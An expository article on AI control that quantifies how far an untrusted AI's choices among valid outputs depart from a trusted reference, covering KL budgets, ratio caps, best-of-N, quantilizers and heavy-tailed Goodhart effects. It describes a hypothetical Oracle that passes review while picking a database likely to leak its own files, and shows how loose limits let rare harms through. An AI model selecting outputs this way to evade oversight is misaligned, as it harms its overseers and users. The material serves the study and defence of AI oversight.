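# Measuring how far an untrusted AI's choices depart from a trusted reference

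## Choice among acceptable outputs and the numbers that describe it

AI control is the part of AI safety that studies how to get useful work from AI systems whose aims nobody can verify. Much of it relies on checks. For example, a developer can run an AI's program against a suite of tests, and a mathematician can run an AI's proof through a proof checker, software that accepts a proof only when every step follows from the ones before. On most tasks, a great many outputs would pass the check, and the AI chooses which of them to hand over. Two programs can pass every test and still differ in the libraries they load or in how they behave on untested input. So a misaligned AI could obey every rule and still always hand over the passing output that best serves its own ends. One response is to compare its choices with those a trusted model, usually a weaker one, would make on the same task, and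 quantify the difference.

In the forum post *How to safely use an optimizer*, a user asks an "Oracle", a powerful but untrusted optimiser, for any output that scores well enough on some test. The Oracle complies, but its output may be "also chosen for a different purpose". A commenter gives the example of a plan to cure cancer that needs a database, where either MongoDB or PostgreSQL would do. According to the commenter, MongoDB shipped with weak default login settings, so a plan that uses it has a good chance of leaking the Oracle's own files to the internet, and the Oracle picks MongoDB every time. Every plan passes review, and even the reasons given in the plans, about MongoDB's flexibility and PostgreSQL's restrictive schemas, are true.

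The *untrusted model* is the AI whose choices are being measured, and P is its output distribution, the probability it gives to each possible output on a task. The *reference distribution*, Q, is the distribution of outputs from a trusted source on the same task. A *valid output* is one that passes the check in use, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a human reviewer. *Selection pressure* is how strongly a model favours some valid outputs over others, compared with the reference. The term does not refer to the pressure that training puts on a model.

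If a task had exactly one valid output, there would be no choice to measure. Developers can reduce the number of valid outputs by putting them into a standard form, for instance by sorting lists whose order makes no difference. But for most practical tasks, the valid outputs differ in how they behave, so the AI still has some choice after they are standardized.

### The measures

The *likelihood ratio* of an output y is P(y)/Q(y), its probability under the untrusted model divided by its probability under the reference. A ratio of 1 means the two models are equally likely to produce y, and a ratio of 8 means the untrusted model is eight times as likely to produce it.

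*Surprisal* is minus the logarithm of Q(y), so it is large for outputs that the reference would rarely produce. Surprisal by itself is a poor sign of selection because it depends only on Q. Any particular long program is very improbable under Q, even one that the reference has just written.

*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio over outputs that come from P:

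KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y)/Q(y)]

The sum runs over all possible outputs. The unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that the log ratio of a single output can be negative. The average is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical. It is infinite if P gives any probability to an output that has zero probability under Q. KL(P‖Q) generally differs from KL(Q‖P), because the first averages over the untrusted model's outputs while the second averages over the reference's.

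*Total variation distance* is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. It equals half the sum of |P(y) − Q(y)| and runs from 0 to 1.

*Best-of-N* is a useful yardstick, though it is a procedure rather than a measure. It draws N outputs from the reference and keeps the one that scores highest. Under any scoring rule, even a malicious one, the likelihood ratio of the result cannot exceed N, because an output's chance of appearing among N draws is at most N times its chance of appearing in one. Much of the literature gives the KL divergence as log N − (N−1)/N, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is only an upper bound. In its counterexample, which has two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula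 is close to the true value when each output is so improbable that the draws hardly ever repeat.

*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) shows how far the formula can be from the actual divergence. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, drawing 64 answers and serving the most common one gave a divergence of 0.73 nats, while the formula's bound was 3.17. The gap is large because answers to such problems often repeat. Long programs seldom do, so the formula should be much closer for them.

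### Eight programs

Suppose a task has eight valid programs and the reference gives each a probability of 1/8, so each has a surprisal of 3 bits. If an untrusted model always outputs the same one of these programs, its likelihood ratio on that program is 8, and its divergence from the reference is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. This is the largest divergence possible for a model that outputs only these eight programs.

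A model might instead pick its favourite half the time and spread the other half evenly over the remaining seven outputs. The favourite then has a ratio of 4. Each of the others has probability 1/14 where the reference gives 1/8, a ratio of 4/7. The divergence is ½ × log₂ 4 + ½ × log₂ (4/7), which is 1 − 0.40, or about 0.6 bits. That is a fifth of its former value, even though the favourite still appears four times as often as it would under the reference.

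The table adds a best-of-8 picker, which ranks the eight programs from worst to best and keeps the best of eight draws from the reference.

| Model | Largest likelihood ratio | KL(P‖Q) | KL(Q‖P) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same program | 8 | 3 bits | infinite | 0.88 |
| Favourite half the time | 4 | 0.60 bits | 0.46 bits | 0.38 |
| Best-of-8 | 5.3 | 1.68 bits | 5.95 bits | 0.65 |

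The formula for best-of-N gives 1.74 bits at N = 8, a little above the true 1.68. At N = 1,000 it gives 8.5 bits, although the true figure cannot exceed 3. The infinite entry in the first row is the extreme case of the asymmetry. KL(Q‖P) is infinite there because the reference sometimes writes programs that this model never would.

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimisation in bits by counting the outcomes that an optimiser would rank at least as high as the one it achieved, and comparing that count with the total number of possible outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives an example with eight outcomes, where reaching the second best puts the optimiser in the top quarter, which is worth 2 bits. Computing this score requires knowing what the optimiser prefers. KL divergence does not require this, which is a large part of its appeal here, because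 an overseer cannot rely on an untrusted model to report its true preferences.

It is easy to misjudge how much one bit of choice amounts to, though, and commenters on the Oracle post disagreed about it. The first said that choosing MongoDB used exactly one bit. Another objected that it was an important bit, not a random one, and so worth far more than one bit in the scheme the post proposes. To reduce the Oracle's choice, the user of that scheme picks a random rule and accepts only outputs that satisfy both the test and the rule. If dangerous outputs are a tiny share of the acceptable ones, a strict enough rule will probably exclude them all and still leave something usable. When two outputs remain, the Oracle has one bit of choice, but the random rule has determined which two, and they may well use the same database.

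Both commenters have a valid point, because they are counting different things. Suppose the reference picks each database half the time, and the untrusted model copies the reference except that it always picks MongoDB. Its KL divergence from the reference is exactly one bit. A one-bit limit therefore still lets the model choose where to diverge, and it can choose the most consequential either-or decision in the plan. The post's random rule removes that freedom. How much damage one bit of divergence can do then depends on how often the reference itself goes wrong.

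### Adding up over tokens and outputs

Language models write one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so the log ratio of an output is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. Averaging over P shows that the divergence of a whole output is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, as *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states for language models. The text before each token has to come from P, because text that the reference wrote would give a different quantity.

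Small departures therefore add up. If the reference is evenly split between two tokens and the untrusted model is split 57 to 43, the divergence at that point is about 0.01 nats, and nobody reading the text would notice it. At 0.01 nats a token, a program of 1,000 tokens has a divergence of 10 nats, or 14.4 bits. An average log ratio of 10 nats corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 22,000.

Divergences also add across a series of outputs, so a hundred such programs come to 1,000 nats. The outputs need not be independent, as long as each divergence is conditional on the earlier outputs. This matters when a model can see its own earlier work and plan around it. Total variation does not add in this way because it cannot exceed 1.

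A total over tokens counts every difference between the models, however trivial. Suppose four of the eight programs load one library and four load another. The model that always returns the same program departs from the reference by 3 bits in the program's text, but by only 1 bit in the choice of library. Grouping outputs together can lower the divergence but never raise it. The 10 nats are therefore an upper limit on the model's departure in any feature an overseer might care about, such as whether the code has a security hole. But almost all of the 10 nats may come from comment style and variable names, or from greater skill, since a more capable model will differ from a weak reference even when it isn't misbehaving.

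### Detecting selection and limiting it

An overseer can use these numbers to detect selection among acceptable outputs or to limit its effect. To detect it, the overseer collects outputs and checks whether they look like the reference's. To limit it, the overseer keeps the model's distribution close enough to the reference's that selection cannot achieve much, even if nobody notices it.

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, Kullback and Leibler introduced KL divergence for the statistical problem of discrimination, which means telling which of two populations a sample came from. KL(P‖Q) is the average evidence that one output from P provides for P over Q. The model that picks its favourite half the time yields 0.6 bits per output, so ten outputs yield about 6 bits, or odds of roughly 60 to 1. These figures assume that the overseer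 knows in advance which program is the favourite, which is usually not the case.

If P and Q were fully known, one curve would serve both purposes. The best way to tell two distributions apart is to flag outputs whose likelihood ratio is above some threshold, and *Integral Probability Boundaries* (Kulynych and Asoodeh, 2026) uses the curve that plots this test's hit rate against its false-alarm rate. In the half-the-time example, flagging the favourite program raises a false alarm on one eighth of the reference's outputs and catches half of the untrusted model's. The same point on the curve also shows that no event with probability one eighth under the reference can have probability above one half under this model.

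A single number taken from the curve can be useful for detection but a poor limit on how often the untrusted model does something. Total variation is the natural measure for detection from one output. In the same example, it is 0.375. If an overseer sees one program that is equally likely to have come from either model, the best possible guess about its source is correct with probability (1 + 0.375)/2, or about 69%. The same 0.375 is almost useless as a limit on rare events. If the reference does something once in a million tasks, a total variation of 0.375 still allows the untrusted model to do it in more than a third of them. Kulynych and Asoodeh describe bounds of this type as loose or vacuous in such cases.

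A low average divergence can hide a large divergence on a single task. Suppose a model copies the reference on 999 tasks out of 1,000 and on the remaining one always picks the same one of eight valid programs. The divergence on that task is 3 bits, but the mean is only 0.003 bits per task. The overseer has almost no evidence of the departure, because even on that task it sees a program the reference would have written one time in eight. A limit of half a bit on every task would still constrain the model there. Conversely, a large divergence can be easy to detect but harmless. A model that opens each program with a comment the reference would write one time in a thousand diverges by about 10 bits per output. A handful of outputs is enough to detect it, though the comment may have no effect.

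*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, 2025) proposes a way to limit harms that are provably undetectable in the output. The method compares the probabilities that several models give to the same outputs. With two models, the chance of an unsafe output is at most some multiple of the chance under the safer one. This holds even if nobody can recognise an unsafe output. The method requires that the safer model produce unsafe outputs very rarely and that the models overlap in what they would write. If they have nothing in common, it may decline to answer.

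## What a given divergence allows a model to do

An overseer who limits a model's divergence from the reference needs to know what harm the model can still do. Suppose the harm, E, is writing a program that leaks a password, and the reference does this once in a million tasks, so Q(E) is 0.000001. The model's probability of doing it is P(E). How high P(E) can go depends on which measure of divergence the overseer limits, and similar-looking limits allow maximums from 2% to nearly 100%.

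### Bounds for a rare event

A *ratio cap* is a rule that no output may be more than K times as likely under P as under Q. The event E is a set of outputs, and P(E) is the sum of their probabilities. Each term in that sum is at most K times the matching term under Q, so

P(E) ≤ K × Q(E)

With K = 1,000, a one-in-a-million event can happen at most once in a thousand tasks.

A *KL budget* is a limit D on the total KL divergence of P from Q. To turn it into a bound on E, sort the outputs into two groups, those in E and those outside it. Since grouping never raises the divergence (the data-processing inequality), the divergence between the two-way splits is also at most D. With p for P(E) and q for Q(E), this means

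p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ D

The part p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is never below −ln 2, and −(1 − p) ln(1 − q) is never negative. Replacing the one by −ln 2 and dropping the other leaves a simpler bound:

P(E) ≤ (D + ln 2) / ln(1/Q(E))

A model can reach the limit set by the longer inequality by multiplying the reference's probability of every output in E by one factor and that of every other output by another. Grouping the outputs into E and not-E then loses none of the divergence. The simpler formula is slightly loose at large divergence budgets and very loose at small ones. For D = 0.01 nats and an event with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference, the simpler formula allows P(E) to reach 5%, while the longer inequality allows 0.16%, which is still about 1,600 times the reference's rate.

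Best-of-N can return an output in E only if at least one of its N draws lands in E. All N draws miss with probability (1 − Q(E))^N, so

P(E) ≤ 1 − (1 − Q(E))^N

For small values this is close to N × Q(E).

### Ten nats, several answers

The 1,000-token program described earlier had a total divergence of 10 nats. Several limits keep a model within that total. One is a ratio cap of e^10, about 22,000, because the average log ratio cannot exceed the largest one. Another is best-of-N with N no higher than about 60,000, where it reaches 10 nats by the formula given earlier.

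| Limit | Highest P(E) when Q(E) is one in a million |
|---|---|
| Ratio cap of e^10 | 2.2% |
| Best-of-N with N = 60,000 | 5.8% |
| Average likelihood ratio of at most e^10 | 15% |
| KL budget of 10 nats | 76% |

The simpler KL formula would put the last entry at 77%.

The KL budget is so permissive because it limits only the average log ratio. At the 76% limit, each output in E is about 763,000 times as likely under P as under Q, a log ratio of 13.5. On the remaining 24% of tasks, the log ratio is −1.4. The weighted average is 10 nats, so the model stays within the budget while exceeding the ratio cap by a factor of 35.

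The divergence needed to make an event certain also grows only logarithmically with the event's rarity under the reference. It takes 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million event and 27.6, only twice as much, for a one-in-a-trillion event. Under a 10-nat limit, the model could still bring about a one-in-a-trillion event on 39% of tasks. Capping the probability ratio at e^10 would limit it to about one task in 45 million.

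Best-of-60,000 has the same divergence as the worst model under the KL budget but does far less harm, because most of its divergence comes from ranking all outputs from worst to best, and nearly all the distinctions in that ranking have no bearing on E. A model that changed only the probability of E, leaving everything else in the reference's proportions, could raise it to 5.8% with a divergence of only 0.58 nats. An overseer therefore can't infer from a measured divergence of 10 nats that an untrusted model is about as dangerous as best-of-60,000, because there is no reason to assume that the model selects by ranking.

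A small enough KL budget can still protect against rare events. Keeping a one-in-a-million event below 1% requires a budget of about 0.08 nats for the whole output. At 0.01 nats per token, the model in the earlier example would use that up in eight tokens.

A cap of K on the ratio of the model's probability to the reference's still allows the model to always produce any event that the reference produces more often than once in K tasks. A cap of e^10, or about 22,000, therefore gives no protection against a mistake that the reference makes once in 20,000 programs. The cap is also hard to meet because it applies to every output. If a model's log ratios average 10 nats and scatter evenly around that average, about half of its outputs will break a cap of e^10, whether or not the model is malicious.

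The third row of the table limits the average of the likelihood ratio itself, without the logarithm. If that average, taken over outputs from P, is at most C, then the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives P(E) ≤ √(C × Q(E)). Very large ratios count in full here, so the model cannot hide them behind a logarithm. The logarithm of this average is the *Rényi divergence* of order 2, one of a family of measures with a parameter α above 1. The general bound is

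P(E) ≤ [exp(D_α) × Q(E)]^((α−1)/α)

As α grows, the Rényi bound approaches the ratio cap, and as α falls towards 1 it becomes useless. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) uses a bound of this form to limit a classifier's hit rate at a given false-alarm rate. In its analysis of normally distributed scores, the best classifier's hit rate was within a factor of ten of the bound for false-alarm rates from one in a million to one in ten. The bound is therefore not badly loose in that setting, but it gets looser at even lower false-alarm rates because it falls more slowly than the true hit rate.

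Total variation limits rare events poorly, as the half-the-time example showed, because the bound adds it to the reference's probability: P(E) ≤ Q(E) + TV. Converting 10 nats into a total variation weakens the bound further. Pinsker's inequality, the usual conversion, gives TV ≤ √(D/2) ≈ 2.24, which is no limit because total variation never exceeds 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which is tighter at large divergences, gives 0.99998. Even the exact total variation can be too large to give a useful limit. A model that spreads all its probability over 1/22,000 of the reference's outputs stays within the ratio cap of e^10, so it can do E on at most 2.2% of tasks, but its total variation from the reference is 0.99995, which allows P(E) to be almost 1.

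### The tightest possible bound

The bounds above cover every model that obeys a given limit. If the overseer can compute the probabilities of one particular P as well as those of Q, a tighter bound is possible for that pair. Kulynych and Asoodeh show that the lowest valid upper bound on P(E) in terms of Q(E) is the hit-rate curve of the likelihood-ratio test, introduced earlier. The same bound applies to any quantity between 0 and 1, such as an error rate.

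Suppose someone wants the event with the highest possible probability under P, but its probability under Q can't exceed a fixed limit. They would add the outputs with the highest likelihood ratio first and continue down the list until they reached the limit. A likelihood-ratio test flags those same outputs. Kulynych and Asoodeh illustrate this with three groups that make up 70%, 20% and 10% of one population and 40%, 20% and 40% of another. The third group has a ratio of 4. An event with probability 0.05 in the first population can fit entirely inside that group, so its probability in the second is at most 0.20. The total variation between the populations is 0.3, which gives a looser bound of 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.35.

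For best-of-N, the whole curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate can be derived. Assume that no two outputs have the same score, and let U be the fraction of the reference's outputs that score below a given output y. Best-of-N returns y only if one of the N draws is y and the other N − 1 all score lower, so the likelihood ratio of y is N × U^(N−1). This ratio grows with U, so a likelihood-ratio test with false-alarm rate a flags the top-scoring fraction a of the reference's outputs. Its hit rate is the chance that the best of N draws falls in that top fraction, which is 1 − (1 − a)^N.

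The simple argument about N misses gave this same bound, and the proof adds that no smaller bound would hold. Best-of-N reaches the bound whenever the outputs in E score highest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) constructs such a case with only two outputs. The unsafe one is rare under the reference, but both pass an imperfect safety check, and the reward model scores the unsafe one higher. Best-of-N therefore returns the unsafe output whenever it appears among the draws. If that output has a probability of one in a million, best-of-N returns it 5.8% of the time with 60,000 draws and half the time with about 700,000.

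Kulynych and Asoodeh compare their best-of-N result with a bound derived from the KL formula and Pinsker's inequality. At N = 10, their result is 83 percentage points lower for events that are almost impossible or almost certain under the reference. Most of that gap comes from Pinsker's inequality rather than the KL divergence itself. For a one-in-a-million event and the same divergence of 1.4 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows a probability of up to 84%, while the two-group inequality allows up to 13%. The exact figure is 0.001%. An overseer who knows only the KL divergence can therefore get a much tighter bound by using the two-group inequality, but that bound is still four orders of magnitude too high.

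They also estimated the exact curve from samples of a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Q was the model under one piece of serving software, and P was the same model under another or with its weights stored at lower precision. They used the curve to bound how far the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests could have changed. When only the software changed, the bounds were fairly narrow, within about 5 percentage points of the original rate on one benchmark. With lower-precision weights, they were loose. These were all versions of one model writing at most 512 tokens, so for two separately trained models writing long programs, even the tightest bound may rule out almost nothing.

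A ratio cap can be loosened so that the model may sometimes break it. For any factor M, let the *excess* be the largest value of P(A) − M × Q(A) over all events A. Then P(E) ≤ M × Q(E) + excess. With M = 1,000 and an excess of 0.001, a one-in-a-million event can reach at most 0.2%. Kulynych and Asoodeh call the excess the hockeystick divergence, and they show that taking the lowest of these bounds over all M gives back the exact curve. For long outputs, where a strict cap would rule out too much, a small excess is a more realistic requirement.

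### Quantilizers

Researchers proposed a system built on the ratio cap well before the current interest in language models. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called it a *quantilizer*, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her work. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a human is to take each one. It ranks the actions by how well they serve a stated goal and picks at random from the top fraction. A 0.01-quantilizer picks from the top 1%.

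Here the base distribution is Q. Picking from the top 1% makes each of those actions 100 times as likely as under Q and all others impossible, so the quantilizer satisfies a ratio cap of 100. This cap implies Taylor's guarantee that if an action can cause harm that the stated goal leaves out, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of Q. The guarantee holds for every measure of harm that is never negative, including harms nobody has thought of. That makes it attractive against an adversary, because the overseer doesn't have to specify E in advance.

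*When to use quantilization* (Ryan Carey, 2019) shows that the quantilizer serves the stated goal best among strategies that guarantee at most K times the base distribution's expected harm. If a strategy makes some action more than K times as likely as the base distribution does, the hidden harm might come entirely from that action, and the strategy's expected harm would then be more than K times the base level. So any strategy with the guarantee must keep each action's probability within K times its base probability. The best strategy under that cap puts as much probability as allowed on the best actions and none on the rest, which is what the quantilizer does.

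Carey points out that a common alternative lacks this guarantee. A designer might penalize surprisal by scoring each action on its usefulness plus a bonus for being likely under the base distribution, then have the system take the highest-scoring action. The system will usually choose one fixed action, whose likelihood ratio is one divided by its base probability, so there is no useful limit on its hidden harm. A penalty on KL divergence is better because the optimal policy under it is random. That policy multiplies each output's base probability by an exponential of its score, so the ratios can still be arbitrarily high if the scores can.

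The optimality result depends on hidden effects being harmful or neutral. Carey also considers hidden effects that can be hugely good or bad, where the overseer knows only that the base distribution has tolerable results on average. Suppose half of the ordinary actions do hidden good worth 1,000 and half do hidden harm worth 1,000. The base distribution averages zero, but a quantilizer that picks from the top half might pick only harmful actions. In this setting, only exact imitation of the base distribution guarantees tolerable results on average. MIRI's summary also lists ordinary actions with very high or very low value as a weakness of the design.

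It also lists repeated games, which are the more pressing problem for an AI that writes many outputs, because caps on individual outputs multiply over a series. Suppose a model makes 20 yes-or-no choices on which the reference is evenly split, and a cap of 2 applies to each. One particular pattern of 20 answers has a probability of about one in a million under the reference, but the capped model can produce it every time without exceeding a ratio of 2 on any choice. If harm can come from a pattern across outputs, the cap has to cover the whole series.

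*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, objects that quantilizing gains little over simply using the base distribution. Sampling from the top 1/K of outputs takes about K samples but yields only log K nats of selection. Ten nats would take about 22,000 samples, and that computing power might be more useful in a larger model. The post also argues that the gain in power and the gain in danger are the same thing, because sampling further into the tail finds more capable solutions but may also find outputs that no well-meaning human would have written. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than a system that optimises without restraint, not to make generative models safer. In the commenter's view, the greater danger is that the base distribution was never safe.

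The compute needed for sampling matters less when the selection comes from an untrusted model's own skill, because nobody has to draw 22,000 samples. The link between power and danger still applies in full, because none of the bounds depends on whether an output is harmful. Each limits rare successes as much as rare disasters. If the reference solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, a model under a ratio cap of e^10 can solve it at most 2.2% of the time. Under a KL budget of 10 nats, a model could solve it up to 76% of the time.

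### Shifts in an average

The overseer often cares more about a quantity than about a single event, such as how many security flaws a program has or how much a plan costs. Let X be such a quantity, with mean μ under the reference. How far can a model with a KL budget of D move the mean?

If X has light tails under the reference, the budget limits the shift well. Suppose X is *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that its tails fall off at least as fast as those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality for KL divergence holds for any positive number λ:

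λ × (mean under P − μ) ≤ D + ln E_Q[exp(λ(X − μ))]

For a sub-Gaussian quantity the last term is at most λ²σ²/2. Dividing by λ bounds the shift by D/λ + λσ²/2, which is smallest when λ = √(2D)/σ. The result is

shift in the mean ≤ σ√(2D)

A divergence of 10 nats lets a model shift the mean by up to about 4.5 standard deviations, and 0.01 nats allows a shift of up to 0.14. If the distribution is normal, the model can reach these limits by moving the whole bell curve sideways.

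For a normally distributed quantity, limits stricter than a KL budget reduce the possible shift only slightly. Best-of-60,000 can raise the mean by about 4.3 standard deviations, and a ratio cap of e^10 allows about 4.1. Compared with a KL budget of 10 nats, the cap gives up less than a tenth of the possible shift but lowers the worst-case chance of a one-in-a-million event from 76% to 2.2%. If usefulness is roughly normally distributed under the reference, a ratio cap is the better choice wherever an overseer can enforce one. The tradeoff is much worse when the useful output is itself one in a million, because the cap then limits the chance of that output to 2.2% as well.

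The formula can fail even when the tails are lighter than in the worst cases. An exponential distribution with mean 1 also has a standard deviation of 1, and a divergence of 10 nats can raise its mean to at most about 13.6, whereas the formula would give 5.5.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if X is heavy-tailed under Q, meaning its tail falls more slowly than any exponential, then the mean of X under P can be arbitrarily high within any positive divergence budget. For light tails, which in their definition include exponential ones, they prove that the shift in the mean is always finite and shrinks to zero with the budget.

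Their construction raises the probability that X exceeds a high threshold t to c/t, and scales down the probabilities of all lower values so that the total remains one. The mean rises by roughly c or more, because the model reaches a value of at least t in a fraction c/t of cases. The divergence is about c/t times the logarithm of one over the original probability that X exceeds t. In a heavy tail that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls towards zero as t increases.

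Suppose the damage done by a program from the trusted reference exceeds t units with probability 1/t³, for every t above 1. The average damage is then 1.5 units. If an untrusted model raises the chance of damage above 1,000 units from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the average doubles to 3 units, and the model's divergence from the reference is 0.013 nats. The model could also reach an average of 3 units by causing damage above a million units in one program in a million, with a divergence of less than 0.00003 nats. If it keeps raising the damage threshold, and exceeds it slightly more often than is needed to double the average, it can push the average as high as it likes while its divergence keeps shrinking.

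Capping the likelihood ratio at 2 rules out the two schemes above, which would need ratios of a million and a trillion. Taylor's cost guarantee does not depend on tails, so this cap keeps average damage to at most 3 units regardless of which outcomes the model makes more likely.

Strictly speaking, a model with a limited output length has only finitely many possible outputs, and a quantity that takes finitely many values cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and treat a quantity as heavy-tailed if a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers. In the example, damage only has to follow the 1/t³ pattern up to a million units for the trick to work at the given KL divergence. They note that financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed. Losses from security failures could plausibly be heavy-tailed too, and a small KL budget would then be a poor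 guide to expected losses.

### Selecting by a flawed score

Kwa and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a reward model to human judgements and train a language model to score well on it. Developers usually penalize KL divergence from the original model, hoping that the reward model's errors stay small on text close to its training data. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton described overoptimization, in which true performance starts to fall once the divergence grows too large, while the reward keeps rising.

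If the reward is true quality plus a heavy-tailed error, some models with almost no divergence from the original earn enormous rewards but are no better than it. To test whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with a reward model called Starling 7B-alpha. The scores were approximately normal. Scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens gave ambiguous results. They also searched directly for token sequences with very high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of divergence and raise average reward by less than 0.03. This is decent evidence against heavy tails in these reward models, though the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences. The tests measured only reward scores, so they provide no evidence about whether real-world damage is heavy-tailed.

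This finding is puzzling because Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty leads to ever higher quality, so overoptimization should not occur. They suspect that the errors are not independent of quality. In one of their examples, the reward model makes large errors on outputs of middling quality and none on very good or very bad ones. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but selecting for extremely high reward still returns middling outputs, because only their errors are large enough to produce such rewards.

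Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) later found the same decline with best-of-N in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* They drew N answers to each GSM8K mathematics problem and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Accuracy rose at first and then fell as N increased. Their theory ties the possible damage to the average likelihood ratio, the quantity in the third row of the table above. If the reward model's mean squared error under the reference is ε² and the better model to be matched has an average ratio of C, then in the worst case every selection method falls short of that model by at least ¼√(C × ε²). Selection thus magnifies errors that are small on average under the reference. The square root has the same form as the bound √(C × Q(E)) for a rare event. The paper proposes a selection rule that penalises the average likelihood ratio instead of the KL divergence, and in its experiments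 the rule's accuracy did not fall as N grew.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) found in *Best-of-Tails* that the right amount of caution varies from prompt to prompt. They ran three small language models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with up to 1,024 draws per question. Accuracy under best-of-N typically peaked and then declined. A best-of-1,024 picker has a divergence of at most 5.9 nats, so the decline began well below the 10 nats of the running example. They estimated the shape of the reward's upper tail for each prompt and penalised large ratios more strongly where the tail was heavy. Their rule kept the early gains without the later decline. However, they use "heavy tail" in a different sense, in which rewards have a fixed maximum and a tail is heavy when many outputs score close to it.

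Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute that best-of-N is the weaker method. They observe that, in practice, best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly beat the more complicated rule of Huang and colleagues. They judge an output by how often people or a strong model would prefer it to one from the reference, and they prove that best-of-N with the right N is optimal by that standard. Too large an N still leads to bad selections. Their remedy penalises the excess over a ratio of M, the same quantity that turns a strict ratio cap into a leaky one. They prove that the remedy's performance does not decline as N grows.

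In all of this work, the developers chose the score in good faith, and its errors were accidents of the training data. The point at which accuracy starts to drop depends on where those errors fall. An untrusted model that selects for E uses its own score, which ranks E highest, so it doesn't rely on errors in a reward model, and even its first nat of divergence contributes to the harm.

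## Telling greater skill from adversarial choice

A strong model can diverge far from a weak reference without selecting for anything harmful, because it more often gives correct answers, which the weak reference seldom produces. To measure harmful selection, an overseer first has to subtract the divergence that comes from being correct.

### Splitting the divergence

Let V be the set of valid outputs, so that Q(V) is how often the reference passes the check. The *valid-only reference*, Q_V, is what remains of the reference after the overseer throws away every failed output. It gives a valid output y the probability Q(y)/Q(V) and gives failed outputs no probability at all. If the untrusted model only ever produces valid outputs, each of its likelihood ratios is a product of two factors:

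P(y)/Q(y) = [1/Q(V)] × [P(y)/Q_V(y)]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over P gives

KL(P‖Q) = ln(1/Q(V)) + KL(P‖Q_V)

The term ln(1/Q(V)) is the part of the divergence due to greater skill. It depends only on the reference's pass rate, so it is the same for every model that always passes. The term KL(P‖Q_V) measures how far the model's choice among valid outputs departs from the reference's. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) uses the same identity to study how a language model can obey a hard rule while changing as little as possible. The distribution that changes least is Q_V, because its second term is zero.

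Suppose the trusted model passes the check once in 1,000 tries. Skill then accounts for log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If the measured total is 12 bits, choice accounts for the other 2 or so. A model would add those 2 bits if it followed the valid-only reference but wrote only programs from one particular set that makes up a quarter of its probability.

The split also tightens the bounds on harm, because the overseer can apply them to the choice term alone. Suppose a harmful program turns up once in a million among the reference's valid programs and once in a billion among all its attempts. A 12-bit divergence from the full reference allows the untrusted model to write that program up to 43% of the time. If the overseer knows that only 2 of those bits come from choice, the limit falls to 13%.

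Real models sometimes fail the check. If the overseer discards the failures, the split still holds for the outputs that pass. Otherwise the divergence has three parts: the divergence between the two models' pass rates, the divergence in their choices among valid outputs (weighted by how often the untrusted model passes), and the divergence in their choices among failed ones (weighted by how often it fails). If the untrusted model passes 90% of the time, the difference in pass rates contributes 8.5 bits, instead of the 10 it would contribute if the model always passed. *ReTaCo* (2026), a paper on training one model to copy another, gives the same three-part split for likely and unlikely tokens.

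### Sampling the valid-only reference

The overseer can draw from Q_V by running the trusted model until an output passes and keeping that output. This takes 1/Q(V) tries on average, and that output follows Q_V exactly. In one experiment by Kim and colleagues, the small model Gemma-2B wrote 30-token texts, and about one in 435 contained the required word "amazing". In another, GPT-2 had to give a story with a sad opening a very happy ending, and about one in 200 tries succeeded.

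An overseer who can read both models' probabilities needs the draws only to estimate Q(V), since Q_V(y) is Q(y)/Q(V). But if that estimate is off by a factor of two, the choice term shifts by one bit. With a pass rate of one in 1,000, 10,000 draws yield only about ten passes, which leaves an uncertainty of roughly half a bit. The measured total is noisy as well. Amini and colleagues warn that the simplest sampling estimate of KL divergence has high variance and can even be negative. Because the choice term is the difference between two uncertain numbers, two bits of choice may be hard to tell from none.

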